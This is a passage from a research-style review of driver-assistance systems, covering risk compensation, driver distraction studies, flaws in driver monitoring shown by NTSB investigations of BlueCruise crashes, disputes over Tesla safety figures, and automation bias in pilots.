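An employer can send feedback to every driver and make a manager follow it up, so workplace coaching is closer to the randomised trials than to an app that people may ignore. Some encouraging evidence comes from research at Vlerick Business School, in which company-car drivers became safer with personalised digital feedback. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) used telematics to compare drivers on similar Uber rides and found that UberX drivers drove better than taxi drivers working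 through Uber. The paper describes a market that relies increasingly on automated measurement, reviews and incentives, but the two groups of drivers may differ in other ways.

Spare points could be a bigger problem at work than in private driving. If a fleet calls in only its lowest-scoring drivers, everyone else has a threshold to stay above, and a courier with forty parcels left has more reason to use up spare points than someone driving to the shops. Professionals also tend to have fewer faults to correct, so they will see more good scores. But a manager can question a driver whose score drops from 95 to 85, even if the fleet's target is 80.

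Fleets are also automating praise. Motive's AI Coach sends drivers a weekly video that recognises what they did well and suggests improvements, according to Electronics Media's *Motive Introduces AI Driver Coaching to Improve Fleet Safety and Driver Performance*. Orsini and colleagues' results suggest that praising a driver for braking smoothly should do no harm, but telling drivers every week that they are comfortably above target is riskier.

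## What do drivers do with the attention that driver assistance frees?

Many drivers use the freed attention for phones, food and the car's own controls. In the most detailed field trial, one group did such things about a third of the time while the car steered itself, and about a sixth of the time when they drove unaided. Drivers also tend to go faster with adaptive cruise control, although it usually keeps them further from the vehicle in front. The effect on crashes is unclear, because researchers seldom know whether the system was on when a crash happened. Nearly all of this evidence concerns private motorists in cars that do part of the driving, so it bears only indirectly on AI coaching. Collision warnings are the closest to AI coaching, since they work much like a coach's live alerts.

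### A month in a car that steers

Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent two Volvo S90s to 29 drivers around Boston between 2016 and 2019. Each driver had a car for four weeks and used it as their own. They could drive manually, use adaptive cruise control, or use Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, which adds lane centring.

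Reagan and colleagues filmed the drivers and had analysts code, second by second, what they did on motorways at speeds above 25 mph. The analysts coded drivers as distracted for holding or using a phone, pressing controls on the console or steering wheel, eating, drinking, grooming, reading or reaching for something, but not for hands-free calls or singing. Under this definition, a driver who held a phone while watching the road would count as distracted, but a daydreaming driver would not.

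Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the trial, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B between the two, and group C after both. The table shows the share of time each group was distracted in the first and second fortnights.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 12%, then 17% | 13%, then 10% | 15%, then 19% |
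| Adaptive cruise control | 8%, then 10% | 15%, then 16% | 19%, then 18% |
| Pilot Assist | 6%, then 19% | 7%, then 25% | 32%, then 34% |
| Hours driven with Pilot Assist | 1.6, then 1.0 | 2.4, then 0.6 | 18.0, then 7.9 |

Groups A and B were initially less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were monitoring an unfamiliar system. By the second fortnight, their distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled. Their distraction when driving manually changed much less, so growing comfortable in a borrowed car doesn't fully explain the increase. Adaptive cruise control alone had a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction.

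The groups used the freed attention differently. Drivers in group A handled their phones more and took both hands off the wheel for 6% of their Pilot Assist time, up from 0.5%. Group B hardly ever let go of the wheel and used electronics less, but the time they spent on activities such as eating and grooming rose from 1% to 24%. News reports about a proposed ban on handheld phones in Massachusetts may have discouraged group B from using their phones.

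Starting to eat because the car is steering is a choice, so it is closer to risk compensation than to complacency. But a driver who already wants to eat may turn on Pilot Assist first, which could be safer than eating while driving manually. Drivers in group B became slightly less distracted in manual driving as they became more distracted with Pilot Assist on, as one would expect if they had moved some tasks to Pilot Assist driving. In groups A and C, distraction rose in both modes.

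### Why one group was distracted from the start

Group C may have been distracted so early for several reasons. The first update had made the lane centring cut out less often, for example where lane lines disappeared at an exit, so the system probably seemed more dependable than it had to group A. But group B had that update too and was distracted only 7% of the time at first, so the update probably doesn't explain everything. Group C's training was also different. Groups A and B heard mainly about where the system worked and its limits, whereas group C heard about its potential benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. For group C, the researchers also recruited drivers who covered at least 100 motorway miles a week, instead of drivers who commuted five days a week.

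Experience with the system may matter most. Drivers in group C averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, while those in groups A and B averaged less than twenty minutes over the whole month. If people relax after a certain number of hours with a system, group C could have reached that point within days, and they would look distracted from the start when fortnights are compared. Reagan and colleagues suggest instead that some drivers adapt almost immediately. Plotting distraction against hours of use would help decide between these explanations.

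The second update added a more insistent reminder to hold the wheel, with escalating colours and sounds. Drivers in group C let go of the wheel for about four seconds at a time, compared with eleven seconds for group A in its second fortnight. But one hand is enough for the steering-wheel sensor, so a driver can still hold a phone in the other. Drivers in group C were still distracted for a third of their time with Pilot Assist.

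All of these figures come from very little driving. Group B's 25% represents about nine minutes of distraction in 36 minutes of driving by up to ten people. For group A, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist were 3.3 times as high in the second fortnight as in the first, but the margin of error runs from slightly below 1 to 11. Group C drove far more, but its heaviest users may have largely determined its percentages. In the raw figures for its second fortnight, the odds of distraction were about twice as high with Pilot Assist as without it. After allowing for repeated observations of the same drivers, the researchers estimated an increase of about a third, which could be due to chance.

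IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist. IIHS then found errors in the video coding, had all the Volvo footage recoded, and raised the figure to more than three times.

Other evidence mostly points the same way. According to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*, regular users of systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla told IIHS that they were more likely to eat or text with the system on. Reagan and colleagues describe one exception, a study that measured drivers' mental workload before and after six weeks with partial automation. The drivers' workload was higher with the system on than when driving manually, and experience reduced it only on a simple stretch of motorway,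 so supervising the car on a busy road may leave no attention to spare.

### Speeding with cruise control

Drivers speed more when adaptive cruise control is on. In *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022) studied 40 Boston-area drivers who borrowed a Volvo S90 or a Range Rover Evoque for about four weeks. In free-flowing traffic, they exceeded the limit 77% of the time when driving manually, 95% of the time with adaptive cruise control, and 96% of the time when lane centring was also on. When speeding, they exceeded the limit by an average of 7.0 mph with adaptive cruise control and 6.1 mph without it.

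The difference was largest, at a little over 1 mph, on roads with a 55 mph limit. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) puts the resulting increase in the risk of a fatal crash at about 10%. The fourth-power rule gives about 7% for an extra 1 mph at those speeds. Neither figure includes the system's other effects, such as keeping a longer gap.

Risk compensation predicts extra speed, but drivers can speed more without feeling safer. Someone who aims for 60 mph in a 55 mph zone will sometimes drift below the limit when driving manually, and cruise control removes those dips. This could explain why drivers were over the limit more of the time, but not why they exceeded it by more, because the average margin includes only the moments when they were speeding. The cruise control buttons might explain the larger margin, since both cars let drivers raise the set speed by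 5 mph at a touch.

Ordinary cruise control also led to much more speeding in euroFOT (2012), a European trial of driver assistance in about 1,000 vehicles. It can't detect other vehicles, so drivers can hardly have been relying on it to prevent a collision. The speed results are therefore weak evidence of compensation, though the extra speed is just as dangerous whatever causes it.

### Longer gaps

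Driver assistance can lengthen following distances. Benmimoun, Zlocki and Eckstein's *Behavioral Changes and User Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control* analyses data from 100 German cars in the euroFOT trial. The owners drove for three months with the systems off, then for nine months using adaptive cruise control and a collision warning as they liked. On motorways, the average gap was about 16% longer with adaptive cruise control on. Gaps of less than half a second were 73% less frequent, and harsh braking was 67% less frequent. Average speed did not fall.

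These drivers had not necessarily become more careful. The shortest gap they could select complied with the legal minimum, which many people ignore when they control the gap themselves. The system made their choice of gap safer but left them free to take other risks, such as looking away. Benmimoun and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the cruise control, since harsh braking didn't fall when only the collision warning was on.

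A collision warning is a better test of compensation, because the driver still controls the gap to the vehicle ahead. In a US field trial, NHTSA found that drivers left longer gaps on motorways and in daylight when the warning was switched on, even when driving manually. This contradicts the prediction that drivers will follow more closely because they expect an alarm to warn them, and it agrees with the i-DREAMS finding that tailgating fell when a display warned about it. But in manual driving, the warning did not reduce the frequency or severity of dangerous encounters with the vehicle ahead.

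Truck drivers using adaptive cruise control with a collision warning also kept longer gaps, according to *Deliverable D11.3* (2012), euroFOT's final report. So at least this benefit extends to professional drivers.

### Crashes and insurance claims

Systems that step in only during an emergency prevent many crashes. *ADAS and Automated Driving* (Moore, 2025) reports that the crashes each system targets fall by 50% with automatic emergency braking, 14% with blind-spot warning and 11% with lane departure warning. Drivers could still be compensating a little, but they can't be cancelling most of the benefit of emergency braking if rear-end crashes fall by half.

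In insurance data, partial automation has shown no clear benefit beyond that of simpler driver assistance features. IIHS (2024) summarises a comparison by its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), of claims for cars with different combinations of features. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding adaptive cruise control or partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs with warning and braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding partial automation to the BMWs brought no significant further reduction.

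Better emergency braking, rather than adaptive cruise control, could account for the entire difference in the BMW result. Cicchino (2024) found in *Convenience or safety system?* that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar. On some models it worked at any speed, while the basic version worked only up to 35 mph.

Insurance claims also include many car-park bumps that partial automation cannot prevent. Cicchino therefore used police records from 17 states to study only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, and compared motorways with slow roads where drivers rarely use the system. The table shows how Rogues with partial automation compared with Rogues that had only the matching crash-avoidance features.

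| Type of crash | Motorways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Lane departure | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

Cars with partial automation had a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but the system may not be the cause. The reduction was even larger on slow roads, where the system is mostly off and so can't be responsible. The people who bought it may have been safer drivers, and their cars were more likely to have good headlights. On motorways, the gap in lane-departure crashes was 43% in the dark and 13% in daylight. BMWs with partial automation had no significant advantage in lane-departure crashes on either type of road.

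A rough calculation hints at harm. If the slow roads show how much safer these owners and cars were without the system, their rear-end crash rate on motorways should have been 0.57 times that of the other Rogues. It was 0.74 times, or 30% higher than expected, though the true effect could be anywhere from a modest benefit to a doubling of the risk. Owners who bought the system may also do more of their driving on motorways, which would produce the same pattern.

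### Why the missing benefit doesn't prove an offset

Crash records show no visible benefit from partial automation. Distraction and speeding may have offset the gains from longer gaps and steadier steering, but there may also have been little benefit to offset. Emergency braking already prevents many of the rear-end crashes that partial automation could address, and because the two use similar sensors, they may miss the same hazards. If the expected benefit was small, its absence from the crash records does not show how drivers behaved.

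Drivers also use these systems too little for any effect on crashes to be easy to detect. Cicchino cites a trial in which drivers had Pilot Assist on for 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If a system is on for 20% of motorway miles and prevents a quarter of the relevant crashes while it is on, the total falls by only 5%, assuming crashes are spread evenly over those miles. For the BMWs, the margin of error ran from 32% fewer lane-departure crashes to 17% more, so a 5% change would be too small to detect. A system that caused a quarter more crashes while it was on would be just as hard to detect.

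Moore estimates that partial automation restricted to American interstates could address only 6% of all crashes and 7% of deaths. To find out whether drivers offset this benefit, researchers would need records of when each system was on, linked to crashes and to video of the driver.

Studies of newer cars have not settled the question. Cicchino reports that a comparison of General Motors vehicles with and without Super Cruise, a hands-free system, found no meaningful difference in motorway crashes. Another study, of Cadillac drivers, found that hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. That is encouraging, but it could also mean that inattentive drivers were slower to notice hazards.

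IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes HLDI's latest analysis, which covers Mazdas built between 2015 and 2023. Emergency braking alone reduced property damage claims by 13%, and the fullest package reduced them by 39%. Newer versions of emergency braking, including one that works in reverse, brought the biggest gains. An alert for tired or distracted drivers, the feature most like AI coaching, added no benefit. It works only after about 20 minutes at higher speeds, so it may have sounded too rarely to reduce claims.

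### Supervised systems on city streets

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive on city streets and motorways, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla has claimed that cars using it are up to ten times safer than human drivers. Drivers who believe this claim have less reason to pay attention. In November 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders, "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive." Tesla's website still says that drivers must actively supervise.

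Reuters journalists examined Tesla's figures in an investigation that Carrier Management published in May 2026. Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag inflated, but compared them with all American crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which were milder. When a former NHTSA statistician counted only airbag crashes for both groups, Teslas using FSD or the older Autopilot system went about three times as far between crashes as the average car, not ten times.

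Even that figure doesn't mean the software makes driving three times safer, partly because Teslas are about four years old on average, while the average American vehicle is nearly thirteen and often lacks emergency braking. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA requires a report if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Tesla therefore leaves out a crash that happens ten seconds after a driver takes over from a failing system.

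Drivers also choose where to use the system. As a made-up example, suppose the system has no effect on crashes, and cars crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million on streets. If 80% of FSD miles are on motorways but only 30% of other miles are, there will be 1.4 crashes per million FSD miles and 2.4 per million other miles, so the system will appear to cut crashes by about 40%.

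Tesla now reports non-motorway driving separately, which partly corrects for differences in road type. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a company chart for these roads, which shows about 5.1 million miles per major collision with Full Self-Driving, compared with 0.7 million for the American benchmark. According to the paper, early users may still favour easier roads and better weather, or be unusually attentive. The paper recommends assessing the driver and software together and counting near misses as well as crashes.

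Human supervision improves the crash record attributed to Tesla's FSD. Former employees told Reuters that they had seen video of drivers taking over at the last second when the software failed to recognise people in crosswalks. If drivers come to trust the software and watch less, some of these rescues won't happen, so a good record with cautious users may not last. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers cars with no human supervisor, so it doesn't show whether a supervised system keeps its driver attentive.

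*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that airbag crashes on non-motorway roads rose by 186% in a year, to 414 between January and September 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of FSD miles driven on those roads rose from 36% to 42%. Without the total miles, the rise in crashes could reflect a worse system, less attentive drivers or more use.

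Regulators don't have the data to check manufacturers' safety claims. According to a letter to NHTSA from two American senators, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), the agency doesn't require manufacturers to report how many miles their systems drive. The senators add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that Tesla nevertheless presented its own figures to the Swedish and Dutch authorities. The figures helped Tesla win approval in the Netherlands, according to The News International's *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (2026), and the company is now seeking approval across the European Union.

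## Can a monitoring system keep the driver watching the road?

A monitoring system can get drivers to respond within seconds, but keeping their attention on the road is harder. The system can detect only outward signs of attention, such as a hand on the wheel, and drivers learn to give those signs while doing something else. The attention reminders in partially automated cars are a kind of live coaching in a single habit, so the evidence about them is more relevant to AI coaching than most research on driver assistance. However, this evidence also comes from private motorists.

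### A month of Autopilot reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 drivers who each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The study came from IIHS and MIT, which also ran the Volvo trial. None of the drivers had used partial automation before, and each got 90 minutes of training. Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, checked attention only by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel. The cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it for monitoring.

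When the sensor detected no turning force for a while, a small grey icon of hands on a wheel appeared on the central display, with a written instruction and a flashing blue light. This first stage was silent and could last about 15 seconds. The icon then turned red and the car sounded one short tone, followed by two. In the last stage the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and the driver could not use Autopilot for the rest of the drive. Before that point, the driver could end the sequence by nudging the wheel or turning one of its scroll buttons.

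The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the first stage, and 16 of those 72 escalated to a lockout.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
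| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

First-stage reminders per mile therefore rose by 26%, and escalated ones fell by 64%. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share of time they spent on phones, food and other distractions rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent looking down or over the shoulder.

The 26% increase in reminders understates how much drivers changed. In the first week, most reminders went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor. Of the 262 reminders per 1,000 miles, only about 20%, or 52, began with both hands off the wheel. By the fourth week, 57% of 331 did, or about 189, more than three times as many. These estimates are rough because the researchers couldn't see the driver's hands in nearly a fifth of cases.

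### How drivers learned the timing

Drivers could respond to the first stage with almost no effort. A driver who wanted to read a message could let go of the wheel until the blue light flashed, nudge the wheel and return to the phone. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people learned, after fairly brief use, when to expect reminders. In their own study, drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both the first and last weeks, but by the last week they took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. About 3% of reminders ended when a driver moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

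The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the display. In the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder, drivers looked at the road 77% of the time. During the reminder, which lasted about three seconds on average, this fell to 56%.

Even so, Mueller and colleagues conclude that strong safeguards can shape behaviour, because drivers learned to avoid the stages that had consequences. In a separate survey they cite, regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked lockouts. The drivers seem to have learned to move the wheel before the tones began, because Autopilot rewarded it. The researchers suggest that drivers might form a better habit if the system escalated sooner or counted how often they needed reminding, but they have not tested either change.

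The evidence on lockouts is limited because four drivers had all 16, and one of them had 12. The fall from nine to one could therefore largely reflect one person's learning. Three of the four tried to turn Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within two seconds at least once, so they may not have understood what had happened. In eight of the nine lockouts where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the first reminder appeared, so some drivers may have thought they were already complying.

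The researchers coded behaviour only during each reminder and for up to ten seconds before and after it. A driver who nudged the wheel in time to prevent a reminder would not appear in the data, so the study can't show how much drivers watched the road over a whole trip, or whether they would have watched it less without reminders. It also describes older software. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles to add new safeguards to Autopilot, according to CBT News.

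### Two fatal crashes with a camera watching

A camera can check where drivers are looking, which a steering sensor can't. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain mapped motorways, uses one mounted on the steering column. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, examined two fatal crashes in 2024 that involved BlueCruise. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

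According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), BlueCruise warned drivers when they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a glance of only 0.2 seconds at the windscreen reset the timer.

In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph struck a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. He had received two warnings to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. BlueCruise classified him as attentive throughout the last five seconds, when he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

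The Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds, and another driver had already changed lanes to avoid it. The NTSB estimates that the Ford's driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. If he was sincere, his behavior was much closer to complacency than to deliberate risk-taking.

In Philadelphia, the Ford was travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone when it struck a Hyundai that had stopped behind a disabled Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. The monitoring system recorded the Ford driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash, but a still image from its camera showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

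NTSB investigators recreated the Philadelphia driver's position in a parked Mach-E, using a male driver of similar height. When he looked directly at a phone held in front of the windscreen, the system classified him as looking at the road, whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera sat too low to see what was blocking his view. The test shows that she could have used her phone without a warning, but not that she did. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone itself.

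### Alcohol, speed and the car's own limits

Over-reliance was only one of the causes that NTSB identified. It estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment. Her speed left her less time to react. At 71 mph, the Hyundai would have been visible for at most five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit, and a car swerving out of the way ahead of her probably reduced that time further.

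Police evaluated the San Antonio driver at the scene and found no signs of intoxication. The driver of the stationary Honda had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why he had stopped there.

The cars also had limits that their drivers may not have known about. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to brake above 65 mph for a vehicle the sensors had never detected moving, because false alarms could cause sudden braking in fast traffic. Ford warned in the owner's manual that the system was not for avoiding crashes, but did not mention this limit. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to respond in conditions like these.

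The NTSB inferred over-reliance from the drivers' behavior, including the earlier warnings and their failure to react. That is reasonable, but their behavior can't establish whether either of them would have watched the road more closely in an ordinary car, or whether the Philadelphia driver would have driven drunk, or so fast, without BlueCruise.

The number of known crashes also doesn't establish how dangerous BlueCruise is. Drivers had covered more than 1 billion hands-free miles with it by autumn 2026, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Ford had reported three fatal crashes involving its partial automation by the end of 2025, but it may not hear about all of them. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB.

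### Recommendations and replies

The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers about repeated short glances away, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight, and warn early enough to keep such lapses short. It asked NHTSA to require every new car with partial automation to do the same and to record how the system was operating before a crash. It also repeated an earlier call for all new cars to have technology that detects when a driver is impaired by alcohol and stops or limits driving.

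The NTSB also recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and limit speeding more tightly. Drivers of the crash cars could switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise. They could also use BlueCruise without the feature that ties cruising speed to the speed limit. With that feature on, they could still set a speed 20 mph over the limit, so the car in Philadelphia could still have traveled at 65 mph.

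Ford told CarPro that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford also called alcohol a key factor in the crashes, although only one of the two Ford drivers was found to be impaired. NHTSA said it had three BlueCruise investigations pending and would review the recommendations, according to CBT News. CBT News also reports that the board concluded an updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes.

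Ford has since announced a second generation of BlueCruise. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that it will handle motorway merges and interchanges while the driver supervises. If it makes fewer mistakes, drivers will have even less reason to watch, so the monitoring will matter more.

### Hands, eyes and awareness

Monitoring systems track the driver's hands or gaze, but safety depends on whether the driver has noticed a hazard and is ready to act. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking. Eyes on the road are better evidence of attention, but the driver may be daydreaming, much as the students in the circuit-board experiment looked at defects without registering them. A driver may even notice a stopped car and do nothing, expecting the system to brake, as drivers did in research cited by the NTSB.

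A very short glance is especially weak evidence of awareness. In a laboratory study that NTSB describes, people watched brief clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. People do much better when half the clips contain hazards, but a driver on a quiet motorway is not expecting one. In a simulator study, drivers who looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took about 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking up, and had more collisions. Those who looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds to respond and had no collisions.

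The reset rule determines how much inattention a system will tolerate. If it warns after T seconds of looking away, and a look at the road lasting r seconds resets the timer, a driver can look away for almost

T / (T + r)

of the time without a warning. With Ford's values this is 5 / 5.2, or about 96%. Requiring a two-second look at the road would lower it to 71%, and also cutting the time allowed away to three seconds would lower it to 60%. Shortening the time before a warning achieves little if a token glance still resets it. With a 0.2-second reset, a three-second limit would still let the driver look away for 94% of the time.

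The same applies to cameras in work vehicles. A fleet can tell little from Samsara's nine-second default for detecting inattention about how well the camera catches repeated short glances, unless it also knows what resets the count. One advantage of a work camera is that a manager can watch the footage and see a phone the software missed.

### What safety ratings test

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*). It rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. When the test driver looked away while holding a phone-sized foam block, the acceptable system, Lexus's Teammate, gave its first warnings after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16.

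The Mach-E received a poor rating even though Ford's reminders met every IIHS requirement for timing and persistence. The ratings also cover other safeguards, such as whether drivers can use the automation with emergency braking switched off. Ford's systems nearly met the separate requirements for driver monitoring, but failed to detect that the driver was holding the block. IIHS published that finding nine days after the Philadelphia crash.

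The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which gives new cars safety ratings, has stricter tests of where the driver is looking. The table compares both sets of tests with the system in the crash cars. Its Euro NCAP entries come from the NTSB's description of the October 2025 criteria.

| | BlueCruise in the crash cars | IIHS, 2024 | Euro NCAP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning after a long look away | 5 seconds | Within 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
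| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | No requirement listed | Warning after a total of 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | No requirement listed | 2 seconds |
| Phone in the hand | Not detected | Must detect a phone-sized block | Must detect a phone at set positions on the wheel |

Euro NCAP's rule on repeated glances would probably have produced a warning in San Antonio, because the driver's looks at the road in the final seconds were far too short to reset the count. Its phone test might not have detected the behaviour in Philadelphia, because the test positions are on the upper left and right of the wheel, below the driver's view through the windscreen, whereas the object in the photograph was at the very top of the wheel.

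These ratings measure whether a car gives the right warning in a staged lapse of attention, not whether its owners are more attentive after a year. The Tesla study suggests that drivers will learn the limits of whatever rule the system applies. Stricter limits should at least make it less dangerous for drivers to push up to them. European law also requires distraction warnings in new cars, so Euro NCAP ratings aren't manufacturers' only reason to include them.

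### Sharing the steering

Another approach is to give drivers something to do. With shared steering, also called cooperative steering, a driver can adjust the car's position in the lane without switching off lane centring. In other systems, any steering by the driver interrupts the centring.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. Ford and Nissan owners had shared steering, while General Motors and Tesla owners did not. Respondents watched videos filmed from the driver's point of view and said what they would do. Owners with shared steering were 40% less likely than other owners to expect to stay hands-free when the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and 48% less likely when the pickup was weaving. On a clear road, the two groups gave similar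 answers about what they would do with their hands.

Most owners in both groups believed their car allowed shared steering, so the difference probably doesn't come from what they knew about the system. The study's lead author suggests that people become reluctant to steer if they have to keep turning the system back on. But the survey compared owners of different makes, who may differ in other ways, and it recorded what they said they would do rather than how they drove.

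The NTSB cites engineering research that offers another explanation. A system that yields easily to the driver's steering also holds its lane less precisely, and a driver who can feel the car wander a little is less likely to rely too much on the system. This works only if the driver's hands are on the wheel. BlueCruise allows shared steering, but in San Antonio the driver wasn't touching the wheel, and in Philadelphia the driver appeared to be resting her forearms on it.

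## How do pilots respond to automation, warnings and better information?

Pilots tend to watch less closely when automation is working well, and in simulators they often act on its mistakes. The evidence that automation leads them to take more risk is much weaker. A sharper picture of the weather may tempt some pilots to fly closer to storms, but warnings about terrain and other aircraft seem to cause little risk compensation. Airlines have long coached crews by analysing recorded flights and giving confidential feedback, though the effect on accidents is uncertain. Nearly all of this evidence concerns conventional automation, not AI, and some of the most useful experiments tested students.

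### A false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials of this kind, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would help them confirm a real engine fire. When the alerting system falsely announced a fire, virtually all the pilots still shut down an engine.

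Afterwards, pilots remembered seeing other indicators confirming the fire that had never appeared. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots may see what they expect to see. A debriefing that relied on the crew's account could therefore miss the error.

Shutting down the engine doesn't prove the pilots trusted the computer too much. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt themselves before they doubt the machine. Some pilots may also have preferred an unnecessary shutdown to the risk of a fire, since an airliner can fly with one engine off. But the pilots had other gauges to check, and their false memories suggest they thought they had checked them.

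### How much of the benefit errors can cancel

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured the benefits and drawbacks of an automated aid. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, where they kept a target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button at points along a route. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave the wrong instruction for 6. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

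| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events among the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly. The total gain was only 5, because students with the aid did worse than the unaided group on the other 12 events. Their omission and commission errors on those events offset about 55% of the benefit. This calculation treats all events as equally important. If the events an aid gets wrong are also the most dangerous, it could do more harm than good even while raising the overall score.

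On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and route tended to follow more of its wrong instructions. This resembles social loafing, although the students answered the questions after the flights and may have been explaining their own behaviour.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies with 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, and telling students that they must check the aid all made no significant difference. But students who learned about both kinds of error followed 2.6 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. They still missed as many unannounced events as the others.

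This is a partial exception to Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias. Training probably helped more with wrong instructions because an instruction prompts a person to check something, whereas they get no prompt when the aid misses an event.

### What pilots think about

Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, asked pilots what they were thinking about while automation did some of the work. Eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged about 11,000 flying hours, flew a simulated descent towards New York. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, another aspect of the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated.

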